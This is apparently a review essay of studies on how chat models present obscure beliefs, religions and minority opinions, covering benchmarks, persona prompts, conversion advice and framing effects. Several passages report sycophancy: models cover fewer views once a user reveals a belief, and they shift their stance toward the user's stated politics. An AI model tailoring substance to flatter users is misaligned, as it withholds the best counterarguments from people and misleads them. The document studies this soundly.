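Attribution can also disappear in a long answer. An explanation might begin with "Antinatalists argue that nobody can consent to being born" and state three sentences later that having children is therefore wrong. The reader can't tell whether the conclusion is the antinatalists' or the model's. Repeating "they argue" in every sentence would be tedious, but the model can repeat it when it moves from a premise to a conclusion.

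Attribution is only useful if it is correct. Llama 3.1 credited Nozick with the maximin principle, which he didn't hold. The error would be easy to miss because the philosopher and the principle are both real, which makes the sentence look well sourced. Models are more likely to make such mistakes about thinkers who rarely appear in their training text.

### Obscure schools

None of these studies asked models to explain antinatalism, a new religious movement, or Georgism, which holds that the value of land belongs to everyone and that governments should tax it. Asghari and Biały chose two of the most famous political philosophers of the 20th century, and The Gospel Coalition tested the world's largest religion. Their results probably overstate how well the same models would explain an obscure view, but they don't measure the difference.

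Asghari and Biały's method would be easy to adapt to Georgism. Suppose two people own equally valuable plots by a harbor, one with a large house on it and the other empty. A model that had learned Georgism correctly would answer that both owners owe the same tax, because the tax falls on the land and not on the house. If the model had learned only that Georgists care about inequality, it might answer that the owner of the house owes more.

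A similar question could test understanding of Benatar. A woman of 40 who enjoys her life asks whether, on his view, coming into existence harmed her and whether her life is worth continuing. Benatar would answer yes to the first question and could also answer yes to the second. A model that confused antinatalism with general pessimism would probably get the second wrong. To find out how much a thinker's obscurity affects the answers, researchers could ask the same models such questions about famous and little-known thinkers. Specialists could then grade the answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

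## Viewpoints left out of general answers

A user who doesn't know that a view exists will learn of it only if the model's answer includes it. For example, a couple who ask a chat model whether to have a second child may never have heard of antinatalism, unlike someone who asks "What do antinatalists believe?"

Any answer omits most of what could be said, so researchers have to choose a standard for what it should have included. They have based that standard on surveys, people's judgments of whether an answer represents them, online discussions, web pages and encyclopedia lists.

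### Religion in everyday advice

Wingate and colleagues based their AllFaith benchmark on a survey of what Americans expect. Its 150 questions don't mention religion but cover topics with extensive religious teachings, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" They asked 27 models each question once and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the answers. An answer earned full credit if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader.

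The average score was 0.084 out of 1, so about one answer in 12 mentioned religion. Most models scored close to 0.1. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion most often, and the researchers wonder whether that comes from training on posts from the social network X.

For the survey, 1,125 American adults each rated ten questions from a pool of 343 on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), and the average rating was about 3 ("maybe"). Religious people gave higher ratings, but even non-religious people gave moderate ones.

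The researchers then kept the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers. The headline figure therefore makes the models look worse than they usually are. Suppose that models mentioned religion in 5 percent of their answers to these 150 questions and in 30 percent of their answers to the other 193. The average would be 19 percent for the whole pool, but only 5 percent for the 150 questions in the benchmark. Each question also had only 32 or 33 ratings, so some were probably selected because their raters happened to have high expectations. A new survey on the same 150 questions would probably find a smaller gap.

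Relevance to religion influenced which questions were included before anyone took the survey, so the pool was not a random sample of everyday questions. Software extracted about 1.2 million possible questions from real ChatGPT conversations, and two language models cut these to about 1,100. The models were told to keep only questions to which a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. The researchers chose 205 of the remaining questions and added 138 from religious organizations and universities, including 60 from Latter-day Saint materials.

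The score of 0.084 comes from questions picked because models had neglected religion in answering them, so it doesn't show how often models leave religion out of ordinary moral advice. It is still a reasonable way to compare one model with another. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole result, since models also seldom mentioned religion across the full pool of 343 questions, where the correlation between people's expectations and the models' behavior was only 0.26.

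The survey also asked about a conversation "between two ordinary people", not one with a chat model. A respondent might expect a neighbor to mention God when asked about grief but not want a chat model to do so.

Scoring answers for religious content requires judgment, even under a very lenient standard. Wingate and colleagues print two answers as examples without religious content. In one of them, GPT-5.4 replies to a user who regrets the mistakes of the past year and suggests talking to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". A spiritual advisor is arguably a religious leader, and counting it as one would have given the answer full credit.

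The paper is also inconsistent about where religion is missing. Its abstract and discussion state that models mention religion more readily for abstract questions about death and truth than for practical ones about grief or marriage. Its results section, however, reports higher scores for grief and happiness than for meaning and purpose. The claim that models treat religion as philosophy rather than as a guide to living therefore needs better evidence.

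A more basic limit for small religions is that the benchmark measures only whether an answer mentions religion at all. A model that ended every answer with "or you could talk to your priest" would get a perfect score without ever mentioning Sikhs, Bahá'ís or the Lisbon community.

### Animals and the charge of promoting a cause

A benchmark for animal ethics would have to settle the same question of relevance. Suppose it asks for a roast chicken recipe and marks down every answer that doesn't mention how chickens live. The obvious objection is that failing to promote a cause is not a harm, so giving the user only the recipe they wanted wrongs nobody.

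Defenders of such a benchmark can reply that a Catholic who gets secular advice about guilt can ask about confession, but an animal can't ask the model to consider its interests. An answer that ignores those interests may therefore leave out someone the decision affects, as well as an opinion about it.

The argument that answers should mention a cause because its supporters speak for someone outside the conversation is too broad if it covers every request. People who campaign against sweatshops, air travel or abortion could say the same, and an answer that mentioned all their causes would be useless. The argument is much stronger when the question is already a moral one. If someone asks whether it is wrong to buy eggs from caged hens, an answer that covers only price and nutrition doesn't address the question, whatever one thinks of veganism.

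Counting how often answers mention animal ethics is also a poor measure of how those answers affect animals. Chatbots already suggest many meatless recipes, as they did in the University of Waterloo's tests. Suggesting lentil curry instead of chicken can help animals without mentioning ethics, but a test that counts mentions would give that answer no credit. Such a test should also distinguish answers that describe the case for animals from answers that endorse it, or it will reward agreement with the people who wrote the test.

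### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let the holders of a view decide whether an answer includes it. Their test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions on which people disagree because of their values, 15 of them political. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person took three questions and did three things for each:

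- They wrote a short statement of their own view.
- They rated the answers of eight models, from 1 to 5, for how far each represented their perspective.
- They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. The number of groups could vary by question. The advantage of this method is that neither a person nor a language model has to decide from the wording alone whether two statements express the same view.

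A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The answer's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, and the model's score is the average over all the questions. A second version weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. For instance, the researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only support for stricter laws (61 percent of people) and one mixed position (5 percent) would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

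The results below include some useful comparisons:

| | Each viewpoint counts equally | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that covers one viewpoint per question | 0.17 | 0.52 if it is the largest |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Viewpoints covered by at least one of the eight | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. DeepSeek V3 scored highest and was the only model to beat a hypothetical model whose answers satisfied only the largest group on each question. The other seven often failed to satisfy even the majority. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups are harder to satisfy because their members don't all agree on whether an answer represents them.

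These scores measure whether people feel represented, which depends on tone and emphasis as well as on inclusion. They are not the share of views that the models mention. An answer could mention all six views on gun control and still score zero if every group felt that it treated their own view thinly or grudgingly.

The sample is also too small to show much about rare views. The 1,208 participants took three questions each, so about 60 people answered each question. A group making up 5 percent of them had about three members, whose ratings decided whether the answer counted as covering their view. A view held by one American in a thousand would usually have no holders among those 60 people, so an answer that left out antinatalism, for example, would not score lower.

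Fair treatment of the two main parties didn't guarantee broad coverage. On the 15 political questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their viewpoint coverage scores with another study's ratings of political slant. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to be rated as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. The comparison included only seven models, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. But it is plausible, because a bland centrist answer can avoid offending either party and still leave out everyone who isn't in the center.

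The researchers also tried replacing the human raters with Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. That figure overstates the agreement because they replaced one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, so most of each ranking could hardly change. Ranking all eight models by Gemini's predictions instead moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first and lowers the correlation with the human ranking to about 0.26.

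### Views from open discussion

People also reveal which views they consider relevant when they argue online. For *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,200 Reddit threads on subjective questions. Their method, PluralEval, splits comments into single claims, groups claims that mean the same thing, and counts how many of the groups a model's answer includes.

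The main finding is that models cover fewer of the views in a discussion once a user reveals a belief. A couple who write "We've always thought that children need siblings. Should we have a second?" may therefore get fewer reasons against having another child than a couple who only ask the question. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and it hides unfamiliar views from the people least likely to look for them.

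The paper's reviewers liked the method but asked for evidence that people would also regard the higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. They wanted the software that matches claims checked as well, and the researchers replied that their additional checks supported the findings. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and the researchers agreed to treat the results as specific to that site. However, a thread has one advantage over a sample of 60 people, because the few people who hold an unusual view can join it and argue for that view.

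A model sometimes leaves out a political position that it would not defend even on request. *POW* (2025) mapped the range of positions that models would argue for. Most of the models it audited would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, left or right, but most would argue for positions further to the liberal left than their default. This range widened from Llama 2 to Llama 4. Asking a model with a narrow range for "all sides" may not produce the missing positions.

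### How wide a range of claims models produce

Surveys and ratings are expensive, so some researchers measure variety directly. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 systems on 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons, and important people and events from 12 countries. They used 200 differently worded prompts per topic and extracted about 70 million claims from the 1.7 million answers. Then they grouped the claims by meaning and calculated:

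diversity = e^(−sum of p × ln p)

Here p is the share of a system's claims that fall into one group. If a system makes four different claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If it makes one of them 70 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each, its diversity is about 2.6. Rare claims therefore raise the measure somewhat, but an even spread raises it more.

Newer models produced a wider range of claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 scored highest. But all 27 models scored below the first 40 pages of Google search results on the same topic. The search results averaged 3,110 and GPT-5 averaged 2,621. The real gap is probably larger, because the method understates the variety of the search results.

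Smaller models produced more varied claims than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so repeat themselves more. Another possibility is that small models make more mistakes. The measure counts false claims the same as true ones, so a model that invented a different founder for the Lisbon community in each answer would score as very diverse.

The researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims covered the English articles significantly better than the local ones for five of the eight countries, and they didn't cover the local ones better for any country. So a person who asks in English about an event in another country will mostly get the account that exists in English.

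None of this tests obscure viewpoints. The country-specific topics all had an English Wikipedia article of at least moderate quality, which excludes most small movements. The study also pooled answers to many prompts, whereas a reader usually sees only one answer.

In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) studied what happens when many users ask the same thing. Their requests to ten models included a story about a well-known chemist and a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians have published about 200 such proofs, but models asked repeatedly tended to give Euclid's. In ten answers to the same request about a profession, a model named only two to four different people on average. All the models together named 2 to 24 percent of the people on Wikipedia's list, depending on the profession.

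A request for someone "well-known" invites a famous name, so choosing Einstein over a physicist few readers would recognize is hardly a failure. The researchers got many more valid names when they asked for several people at once, or for someone else in a follow-up message. The models had learned about these people but didn't mention them by default. When the researchers kept asking for new names, however, some models began to name people who didn't qualify, and 71 percent of the names from Qwen 2.5 were invalid.

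If models handle viewpoints as they handle physicists, a user can recover some of what a general answer omits by asking "What else do people think?" This is only an analogy, however, and it also suggests that some of the extra answers will be made up, which would be hard to spot in a list of obscure philosophies.

Models also tend to miss unusual material. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compared five small open models with people on tasks such as thinking of uses for a rope and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The models covered less of what people wrote than an equal number of other people did, and the gap was largest for the responses least like the rest. Adding more models brought diminishing gains in coverage. These were creative tasks, so the results don't show that the pattern holds for opinions about ethics.

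Language models can omit even disputes over facts. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 claims that Wikidata, a public database, records as disputed. No model reliably mentioned the dispute, and letting the models reason before answering hurt their performance more than it helped.

### Summaries of 1,000 opinions

In all of these tests, a view might be missing because the model never learned it. That can't explain a view missing from a summary, because the model is given every opinion it has to summarize. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports a test in which 1,000 Americans gave their opinion on tariffs and another 1,000 described how AI had changed their lives. Both groups also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Models then summarized each set of responses, and a scoring model rated from 0 to 1 how well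 the summary represented each opinion.

All the models represented the self-described minority less well than the rest, with a gap of up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers divided the opinions at random into groups similar in size to the original ones, the gap fell to 0.002 or less, so the difference in group size alone doesn't explain it.

But people are poor judges of whether they are in a minority. One self-described dissenter wrote that the effect of the tariffs was uncertain and more data was needed, as many others had. The researchers therefore used software to find opinions that were unusual, such as the idea that tariffs help restart conversations about race. The summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Fewer than one in ten of the people in either the self-described or the software-identified minority belonged to both,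 so the two results are largely independent.

These gaps are small, and the scoring model is imperfect. Its ratings correlated with people's at about 0.48, which is moderate, though much better than any general chat model's. It might, for example, give low scores to vaguely worded opinions, and the self-described minority often sounded unsure.

A good summary should also give rare opinions less room than common ones. A page that condenses 1,000 opinions can't give the one person who connects tariffs with race as much room as the hundreds who worry about prices. A city council that reads the summary to learn what residents want needs to know which concerns are common. But if the council is looking for arguments that nobody had considered, a summary that drops the unusual opinions has failed. The people who commission a summary should say which purpose they want it to serve.

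### Training models to present several views

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that after ordinary post-training, a model tends to combine in one long answer the information that the pretrained model spreads over several answers.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a model to do it deliberately. They start from a collection of social situations, each with a list of at least five perspectives. The model writes several answers about a situation, and each answer lists its perspectives and then summarizes them for the user. A second program compares the listed perspectives with the reference list and pairs them off one to one, so that a model can't earn credit twice by rephrasing the same point. The answer then gets a reward:

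reward = a × coverage + b × distinctness + a small bonus for the right format

Distinctness is the number of different perspectives in the answer divided by the total number it lists, and a and b set the weight of each part. Training makes answers that score above the average for their situation more likely and the others less likely.

After training, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 46.7 on a test of how well its answers matched the reference perspectives. The untrained version scored 16.6 with a similar prompt, and 27.2 when explicitly told to present several perspectives. The trained model also beat OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has 20 billion parameters. So a small model can learn to offer a range of views without being asked, and training works better than an instruction.

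The reward doesn't measure validity, though, which is the share of an answer's viewpoints that real people hold. Suppose the reference list has five perspectives on having a second child. The model lists six, one of which repeats another, and three of them match the list. Its coverage is 3/5 and its distinctness is 5/6, or 83 percent. If it adds a seventh perspective that nobody has ever held, its coverage stays the same and its distinctness rises to 6/7, or 86 percent, so the reward increases even though the answer is worse.

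Another risk is that the reference lists themselves omit minority views, because a language model wrote the original perspectives and people reviewed them afterwards. Reviewers can easily remove a bad perspective, but they are less likely to notice that a small religion's view is missing. Training on such lists could teach a model to give five familiar views every time, and it could then score highly while leaving out the same views as before.

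Answers that always present several perspectives are also longer, and many people want advice rather than a survey of opinion. The reward also does not depend on how well evidence supports each perspective. Fu and colleagues trained on moral and social situations, where evidence matters less, but a model that answered questions about vaccines the same way would produce false balance.

### When a small view should get little space

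Poole-Dayan and colleagues borrow a definition of the "reasonable" views that an answer should include. A view is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. Young-earth creationism lacks such evidence but arguably has enough support in the United States to qualify. Antinatalism has little popular support, so it qualifies only if a philosophical argument counts as evidence.

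On a factual question, such as the age of the universe, the first half should be decisive. An answer could still mention creation stories as beliefs if the reader were writing a lesson for a religious school, because the beliefs would then be part of the subject.

The number of people who hold a view is a worse guide on moral questions. Opponents of slavery were once a small minority in many countries, and an answer that gave them space in proportion to their numbers would have left out the best argument available. Weighting viewpoints by size, as OvertonBench's second score does, has this effect. It suits a reader who wants to know what the public thinks, but a reader deciding what to do needs the arguments that could change the decision, and an argument's popularity is weak evidence that it is sound.

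The number of possible moral positions is unlimited and most are deservedly unpopular, so unpopularity alone isn't a reason to mention one. A model could instead mention a view when the argument for it is serious, bears on the user's decision, and is probably one the user hasn't considered. Benatar's asymmetry would meet this test when someone asks whether it is right to have children, but not when a couple with one child ask how far apart to space the next.

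The relevant views also depend on who is asking. Wu and Bodhwani point out that researchers could use different reference sets for different populations. An answer about forgiveness that never mentions God may seem adequate to a reader in Prague but strange to one in Lagos. But a model usually has little information about the user, and guessing a person's religion from a name or country would often be wrong and sometimes offensive. Wingate and colleagues suggest that the model could ask whether the user would like a religious perspective.

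Much of the conflict disappears if a viewpoint can be included without getting equal space. The couple deciding about a second child could get four paragraphs on money, sleep, age and the first child, followed by one sentence saying that some religions regard children as a duty or a blessing, while some philosophers think it wrong to have any. That sentence takes a few seconds to read and introduces interested readers to views they would not have known to ask about.

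Kirsten and colleagues accept that a single standard answer is often right, but they worry more about its effect when millions of people receive it. People can still hear about antinatalism elsewhere if one adviser never mentions it, but the view becomes harder to discover if most couples get advice from the same few models and all of them leave it out, even though each answer is sensible on its own.

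## Speaking for adherents and advising on their beliefs

Users might ask a chat model to do more than describe a belief. Someone who wants to understand antinatalism might ask it to argue as an antinatalist would. A user who is already drawn to a belief might ask whether to adopt it, and answering requires some attitude towards people joining or leaving the group.

### Why a persona can sound like an outsider

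Researchers call an instruction such as "Speak as a blind person living in America" a persona prompt. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that such prompts lead models to misrepresent a group and to understate the differences among its members.

One problem is misportrayal, in which the model sounds more like outsiders' idea of a group than like its members. People rarely mention their identity when they write. A blind woman who posts her opinion on immigration usually has no reason to mention that she is blind, so a model can't learn to connect that opinion with blindness. When the words "blind person" do appear in a text, a sighted person may well have written it. For example, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border when it discussed immigration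 as a person with impaired vision.

Wang and colleagues attribute the other fault, flattening, to pretraining, which trains a model to predict likely text. This part of their argument is weaker, because much of the narrowing probably comes from post-training, as in the earlier example of opinions about having children. All four models they tested had some form of post-training, and they themselves suggest that it made the GPT models especially uniform.

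### Comparing personas with real people

To test for both faults, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States from 16 groups defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. They asked members of each group to answer questions as themselves, and people outside it to answer as if they were members. In the summer of 2023, they gave the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna, which was trained on data with moralizing answers removed. Each model answered 100 times per persona.

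The researchers then checked whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations. They used six measures, based on shared words, similarity of meaning, and ratings of each answer on a five-point scale. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per persona on the question of what life is like for such a person in America, and 48 on two political questions. The table shows in how many of these comparisons the model's answers were significantly closer to the imitations.

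| Persona | Own life (of 24) | Politics (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 | 32 |

The comparisons are not independent, since all six measures use the same answers. Still, the result for White people shows that misportrayal isn't confined to small or marginalized groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others. When the models judged whether a message was offensive or rewrote a text more positively, the personas made little difference and the researchers found no misportrayal.

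Flattening was more widespread, with all four models giving less varied answers than real people on every question, by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, the 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. When answering as nonbinary people, the models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Real participants described more complicated situations, and one used both "he" and "they".

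The researchers tried three remedies:

- Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. It helped less with White personas.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, increased variety. GPT-4 became incoherent before it matched people on any measure of variety in meaning.
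- For users who only want a wide range of ideas, personas based on hobbies or personality types worked at least as well as personas based on race, gender, age or disability.

None of the 16 groups was a religion or a philosophical school, and personas based on a belief differ in two ways. First, they should be alike in some respects, because every antinatalist thinks there is something wrong with having children. Flattening is a fault only where antinatalists disagree, for example about whether to hope that other species flourish after humanity. Second, adherents often name their view when they write about it, so a model has more chance to learn how they talk. Misportrayal may therefore be mild for effective altruists, who write a lot about themselves, and worse for a group described mainly by its critics.

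The British study of the ideological Turing test already collected reasons written by vegans and imitations written by non-vegans. Researchers could have a model write its own set and check which of the two it more closely resembles.

### Personas in newer models

Later studies find similar faults in newer models. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared five models and found that nonbinary personas described themselves with the least variety and the most stereotyped vocabulary, while male personas usually did best. Models playing Hispanic people switched out of English in up to 10.5 percent of their self-descriptions, compared with at most 0.8 percent for other racial groups.

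*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. They were least accurate for people with less education, low incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Depending on the topic, the models made groups too similar or too different.

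A model that always gives a group's most common answer can both flatten the group and exaggerate its difference from other groups. Suppose that 60 percent of one party and 40 percent of another support a policy. The model will report 100 percent support in the first party and none in the second, which removes all disagreement within the parties and turns a gap of 20 points into one of 100. Its estimate for each party is off by 40 points. If the parties are the same size, guessing the overall average of 50 percent for both would be off by only 10.

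In a Pew Research Center test, synthetic survey respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). The main report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), adds that errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults.

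Two models can also apply different stereotypes to the same people. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Gemini answered as Republicans and Democrats after receiving briefing material. GPT-5.1's personas were too hostile to the other party, while Gemini's were too favorable to their own. Both models' stereotypes seemed to override the briefing. A user who asks for a debate between an antinatalist and a Catholic might therefore get more hostility than real people with those views would show, and how much more could depend on the model.

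### Giving the model more to work with

Giving a model more information about a particular person reduces flattening. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compared simulated people in a study of attitudes to retirement. Those based on a real person's earlier survey answers varied more on all four scales than those based only on demographic facts. They also reproduced an interaction among three factors that the demographic versions missed.

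However, more variety doesn't guarantee accuracy. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which "digital twins", models set up to imitate specific individuals, failed to reproduce those individuals' views. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a method for choosing personas to match the worldwide distribution of personality traits. The resulting set came about 32 percent closer to that distribution than the best earlier set, but this did not fix misportrayal or flattening.

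*Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that even a detailed persona will oversimplify people, because it treats identity as a fixed attribute when people act differently in different situations. A member of the Lisbon community might defend its teaching on marriage to a journalist but question it among friends. A persona with a long biography could still defend it every time.

Users rarely have survey data about an adherent, but they can often find something an adherent wrote. Asking a model to answer as the writer of a particular essay would give it an insider's words and a more specific position than the label "antinatalist". The studies of survey answers suggest this approach is promising, though they did not test it.

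### Personas for people who are not in the room

Some researchers use personas to bring neglected views into a discussion. In an early example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 whether a man needs to pay a bride price, as described in *Your Large Language Model is Secretly a Fairness Proponent*. It answered yes and cited cultural tradition, but when they told it to answer as a feminist activist, it gave a very different view. The researchers built a system that invents relevant roles, has them debate and summarizes the result.

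The method shows that a model may be able to express a view that its default answer omits, but the method can also add stereotypes. The system adds detail to a role by prompting a model to name someone that person might admire. In the researchers' example, an African-American chief executive admires Martin Luther King, so race has shaped the character before the debate begins.

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried personas in live discussions among nineteen students at a three-day assembly on making their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered, and most already cared about the subject. During a one-hour session, GPT-4o read a transcript of each small group's conversation and proposed three people whose perspectives were missing, such as a local shop owner or a member of the maintenance staff. For each, it wrote what that person would object to, what the students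 had overlooked and what the person might ask an expert.

The students agreed that the tool prompted discussion of missing perspectives, with an average rating of 6.16, apparently out of 7. One said that Tony, a business owner, "can't afford to care" about climate change the way the students did. Some groups took questions about small businesses to the expert panel, although they rejected most of the generated questions. Several students found the questions too general, possibly in part because GPT-4o had been instructed to keep them "relatively general".

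Students also reported 0.68 points more empathy for people who disagreed with them than they had before the assembly. But they had taken part in other discussions that day, and the trial had no comparison group, so the tool may not have caused the change. Fulay and Roy also didn't ask any shop owners or maintenance workers whether the personas represented them. The trial therefore shows that a persona can remind people of a neglected interest, but it doesn't show that a persona can speak accurately for the people who have that interest. One student warned that such tools might become a poor substitute for inviting the people themselves.

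### Advice on changing religion

When a user is thinking of changing religion, the model's attitude to each group matters more than how well it can imitate members. In their May 2026 conversion study, Israelsen and colleagues measured this attitude in 20 models across 14 groups, using the judge's seven-point scale from discouragement to encouragement.

Let J be a religion's average score for joining, L its average score for leaving and R the number of religions. The researchers paired the asymmetry measure with a second one, supportiveness, which compares the scores with 4, the middle of the scale:

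supportiveness = (1/R) × sum over all religions of (J + L − 8)

asymmetry = (1/R) × sum over all religions of |J − L|

Suppose that a model advises on three religions and its answers get these invented scores:

| Leaving | Joining A | Joining B | Joining C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 5 |
| B | 6 | – | 4 |
| C | 5 | 4 | – |

Religion A averages 5.5 for joining and 3.5 for leaving, B averages 3 and 5, and C averages 4.5 for both. Supportiveness is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67, so the model slightly encourages change. Asymmetry is (2 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1.33, because the model favors A and disfavors B by two points each.

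Each answer counts once as joining one religion and once as leaving another, so the gaps between joining and leaving must add up to zero, as they do here (+2, −2 and 0). If a model favors some religions by this measure, it must disfavor others, so a religion's position depends partly on which other religions are in the test.

Anthropic's models discouraged change on average, while all the others encouraged it. Grok 4.20 was the most asymmetric. All 20 models favored Catholicism and disfavored Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that a model would encourage joining were 67 percent lower for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that it would encourage leaving were 58 percent higher.

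The number of adherents can't explain these results by itself. The Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, both small compared with Catholicism, were among the three most favored groups on average, while the Jehovah's Witnesses, also a small group, were the least favored. The models also disfavored atheists and agnostics, but differently. They generally supported people who wanted to become atheists, but supported those who wanted to stop being atheists even more.

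Averages also hide disagreement between models. Buddhism came out nearly even overall because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored it while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and two Chinese models strongly disfavored it. A person thinking of becoming a Buddhist could get different advice depending on which model they asked.

Israelsen and colleagues infer that post-training plays a crucial role, because differences between models, including in how they treated particular religions, accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in scores. But the models' developers also use different pretraining data, so this comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining data from those of post-training.

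The pattern held when the researchers varied the wording to change whether the user had already decided, how attached they were to their old religion and whether their family supported them. The scores changed, but the religions kept roughly the same relative positions. That test covered only three models and four religions, and the main study used single questions with no information about the user beyond the religions involved. Most of the researchers work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Latter-day Saints, one of the 14 groups in the study.

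### When unequal advice is justified

Israelsen and colleagues don't call every asymmetry bias, partly because some religions don't accept new members. Religions also differ in how much commitment they demand and how they affect members' families and friendships, and good advice should reflect these differences. When a Protestant was drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, GPT 5.4 acknowledged their strong community and serious Bible study. It also warned about pressure to conform and the shunning of people who leave, which someone about to join would want to know about.

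But concern about shunning can't fully explain the models' advice. Shunning harms people who leave, so a model responding only to that harm would also advise members to be careful about leaving. The models instead encouraged leaving more than joining. Their advice may reflect the view that leaving is worth the harm, but that view is a judgment about the religion, and its members would dispute it.

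Practical difficulties don't explain the slant in some answers. DeepSeek told an atheist drawn to Sikhism that this was "a move toward meaning, community, and ethical living", which implies that atheists have less of all three. Llama 4 Maverick advised a Catholic drawn to agnosticism to explore their doubts through prayer and scripture. Both answers favored one side without stating anything false about a religion.

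To tell fair warnings from biased ones, researchers could list the practical drawbacks of joining and leaving each group, such as losing contact with family, and have current and former members check the list. They could then test whether a model mentions each drawback equally often for all the groups it applies to. A model that warned about shunning only when discussing Jehovah's Witnesses would fail if other groups on the list also practiced it.

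### How the user's words and politics change the answer

In the conversion study, the user showed sympathy for the new religion but used neutral language. Real users often reveal their opinions through their choice of words. *Framing the Narrative* measured how much this matters, using ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. It varied three things:

- contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants"
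- built-in premises, such as immigrants putting pressure on public services or helping the economy grow
- a short biography of the user, including their politics, race, gender, age and education

The researchers placed each answer on a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other. The table shows how far apart the answers were when the prompts leaned in opposite directions.

| What the prompt changed | Difference in the model's stance |
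|---|---|
| Contested terms | 0.74 points on average |
| Built-in premise | 1.14 points on average |
| Liberal or conservative user | 0.61 (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B) |

In each case, the models moved towards the user's apparent position. The user's stated politics mattered far more than race, gender, age or education, which had small and inconsistent effects. A model told only that a user is a 60-year-old woman will therefore probably not change its stance much, but it may if she also says she is conservative.

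The effect of premises is partly reasonable. Someone who asks about pressure on hospitals should get an answer about hospitals, which will sound less favorable to immigration than an answer about economic growth. In the multiple-choice version, models also rated different statements, so it did not measure whether their position on a single policy changed. The effect of contested terms is harder to defend because the underlying question stayed the same, though "illegal" and "undocumented" carry different assumptions.

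Contested terms reversed the side that closed models supported in 7.3 percent of multiple-choice comparisons but only 1.2 percent of written ones. The researchers tested the biographies only with multiple-choice questions, so the biographies' effect on ordinary conversation may be smaller. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59 percent of prompts with a biography, and failed more often when the user was conservative, so the researchers left it out of that comparison.

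### An adherent and an opponent ask about the same movement

Two people might ask about a campaign to ban fur farming. A supporter writes, "I'm on the left. How can we end the torture of animals on fur farms?" An opponent writes, "I'm a conservative. How can farmers protect their livelihoods from animal rights extremists?" Each message contains a political identity, loaded words and a premise. *Framing the Narrative* tested these signals separately, so it's unclear whether their effects add up, but each would make the two answers differ more.

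The model should give the two users the different kinds of help they want, but the campaign's demands, the evidence about how the animals live and the likely cost to farmers don't depend on who is asking. If the model adapts these too, the supporter and the opponent of a ban may each miss the best arguments against their position, which their own side is least likely to provide. The earlier finding that models cover fewer views in a Reddit discussion once a user reveals a belief supports this concern.

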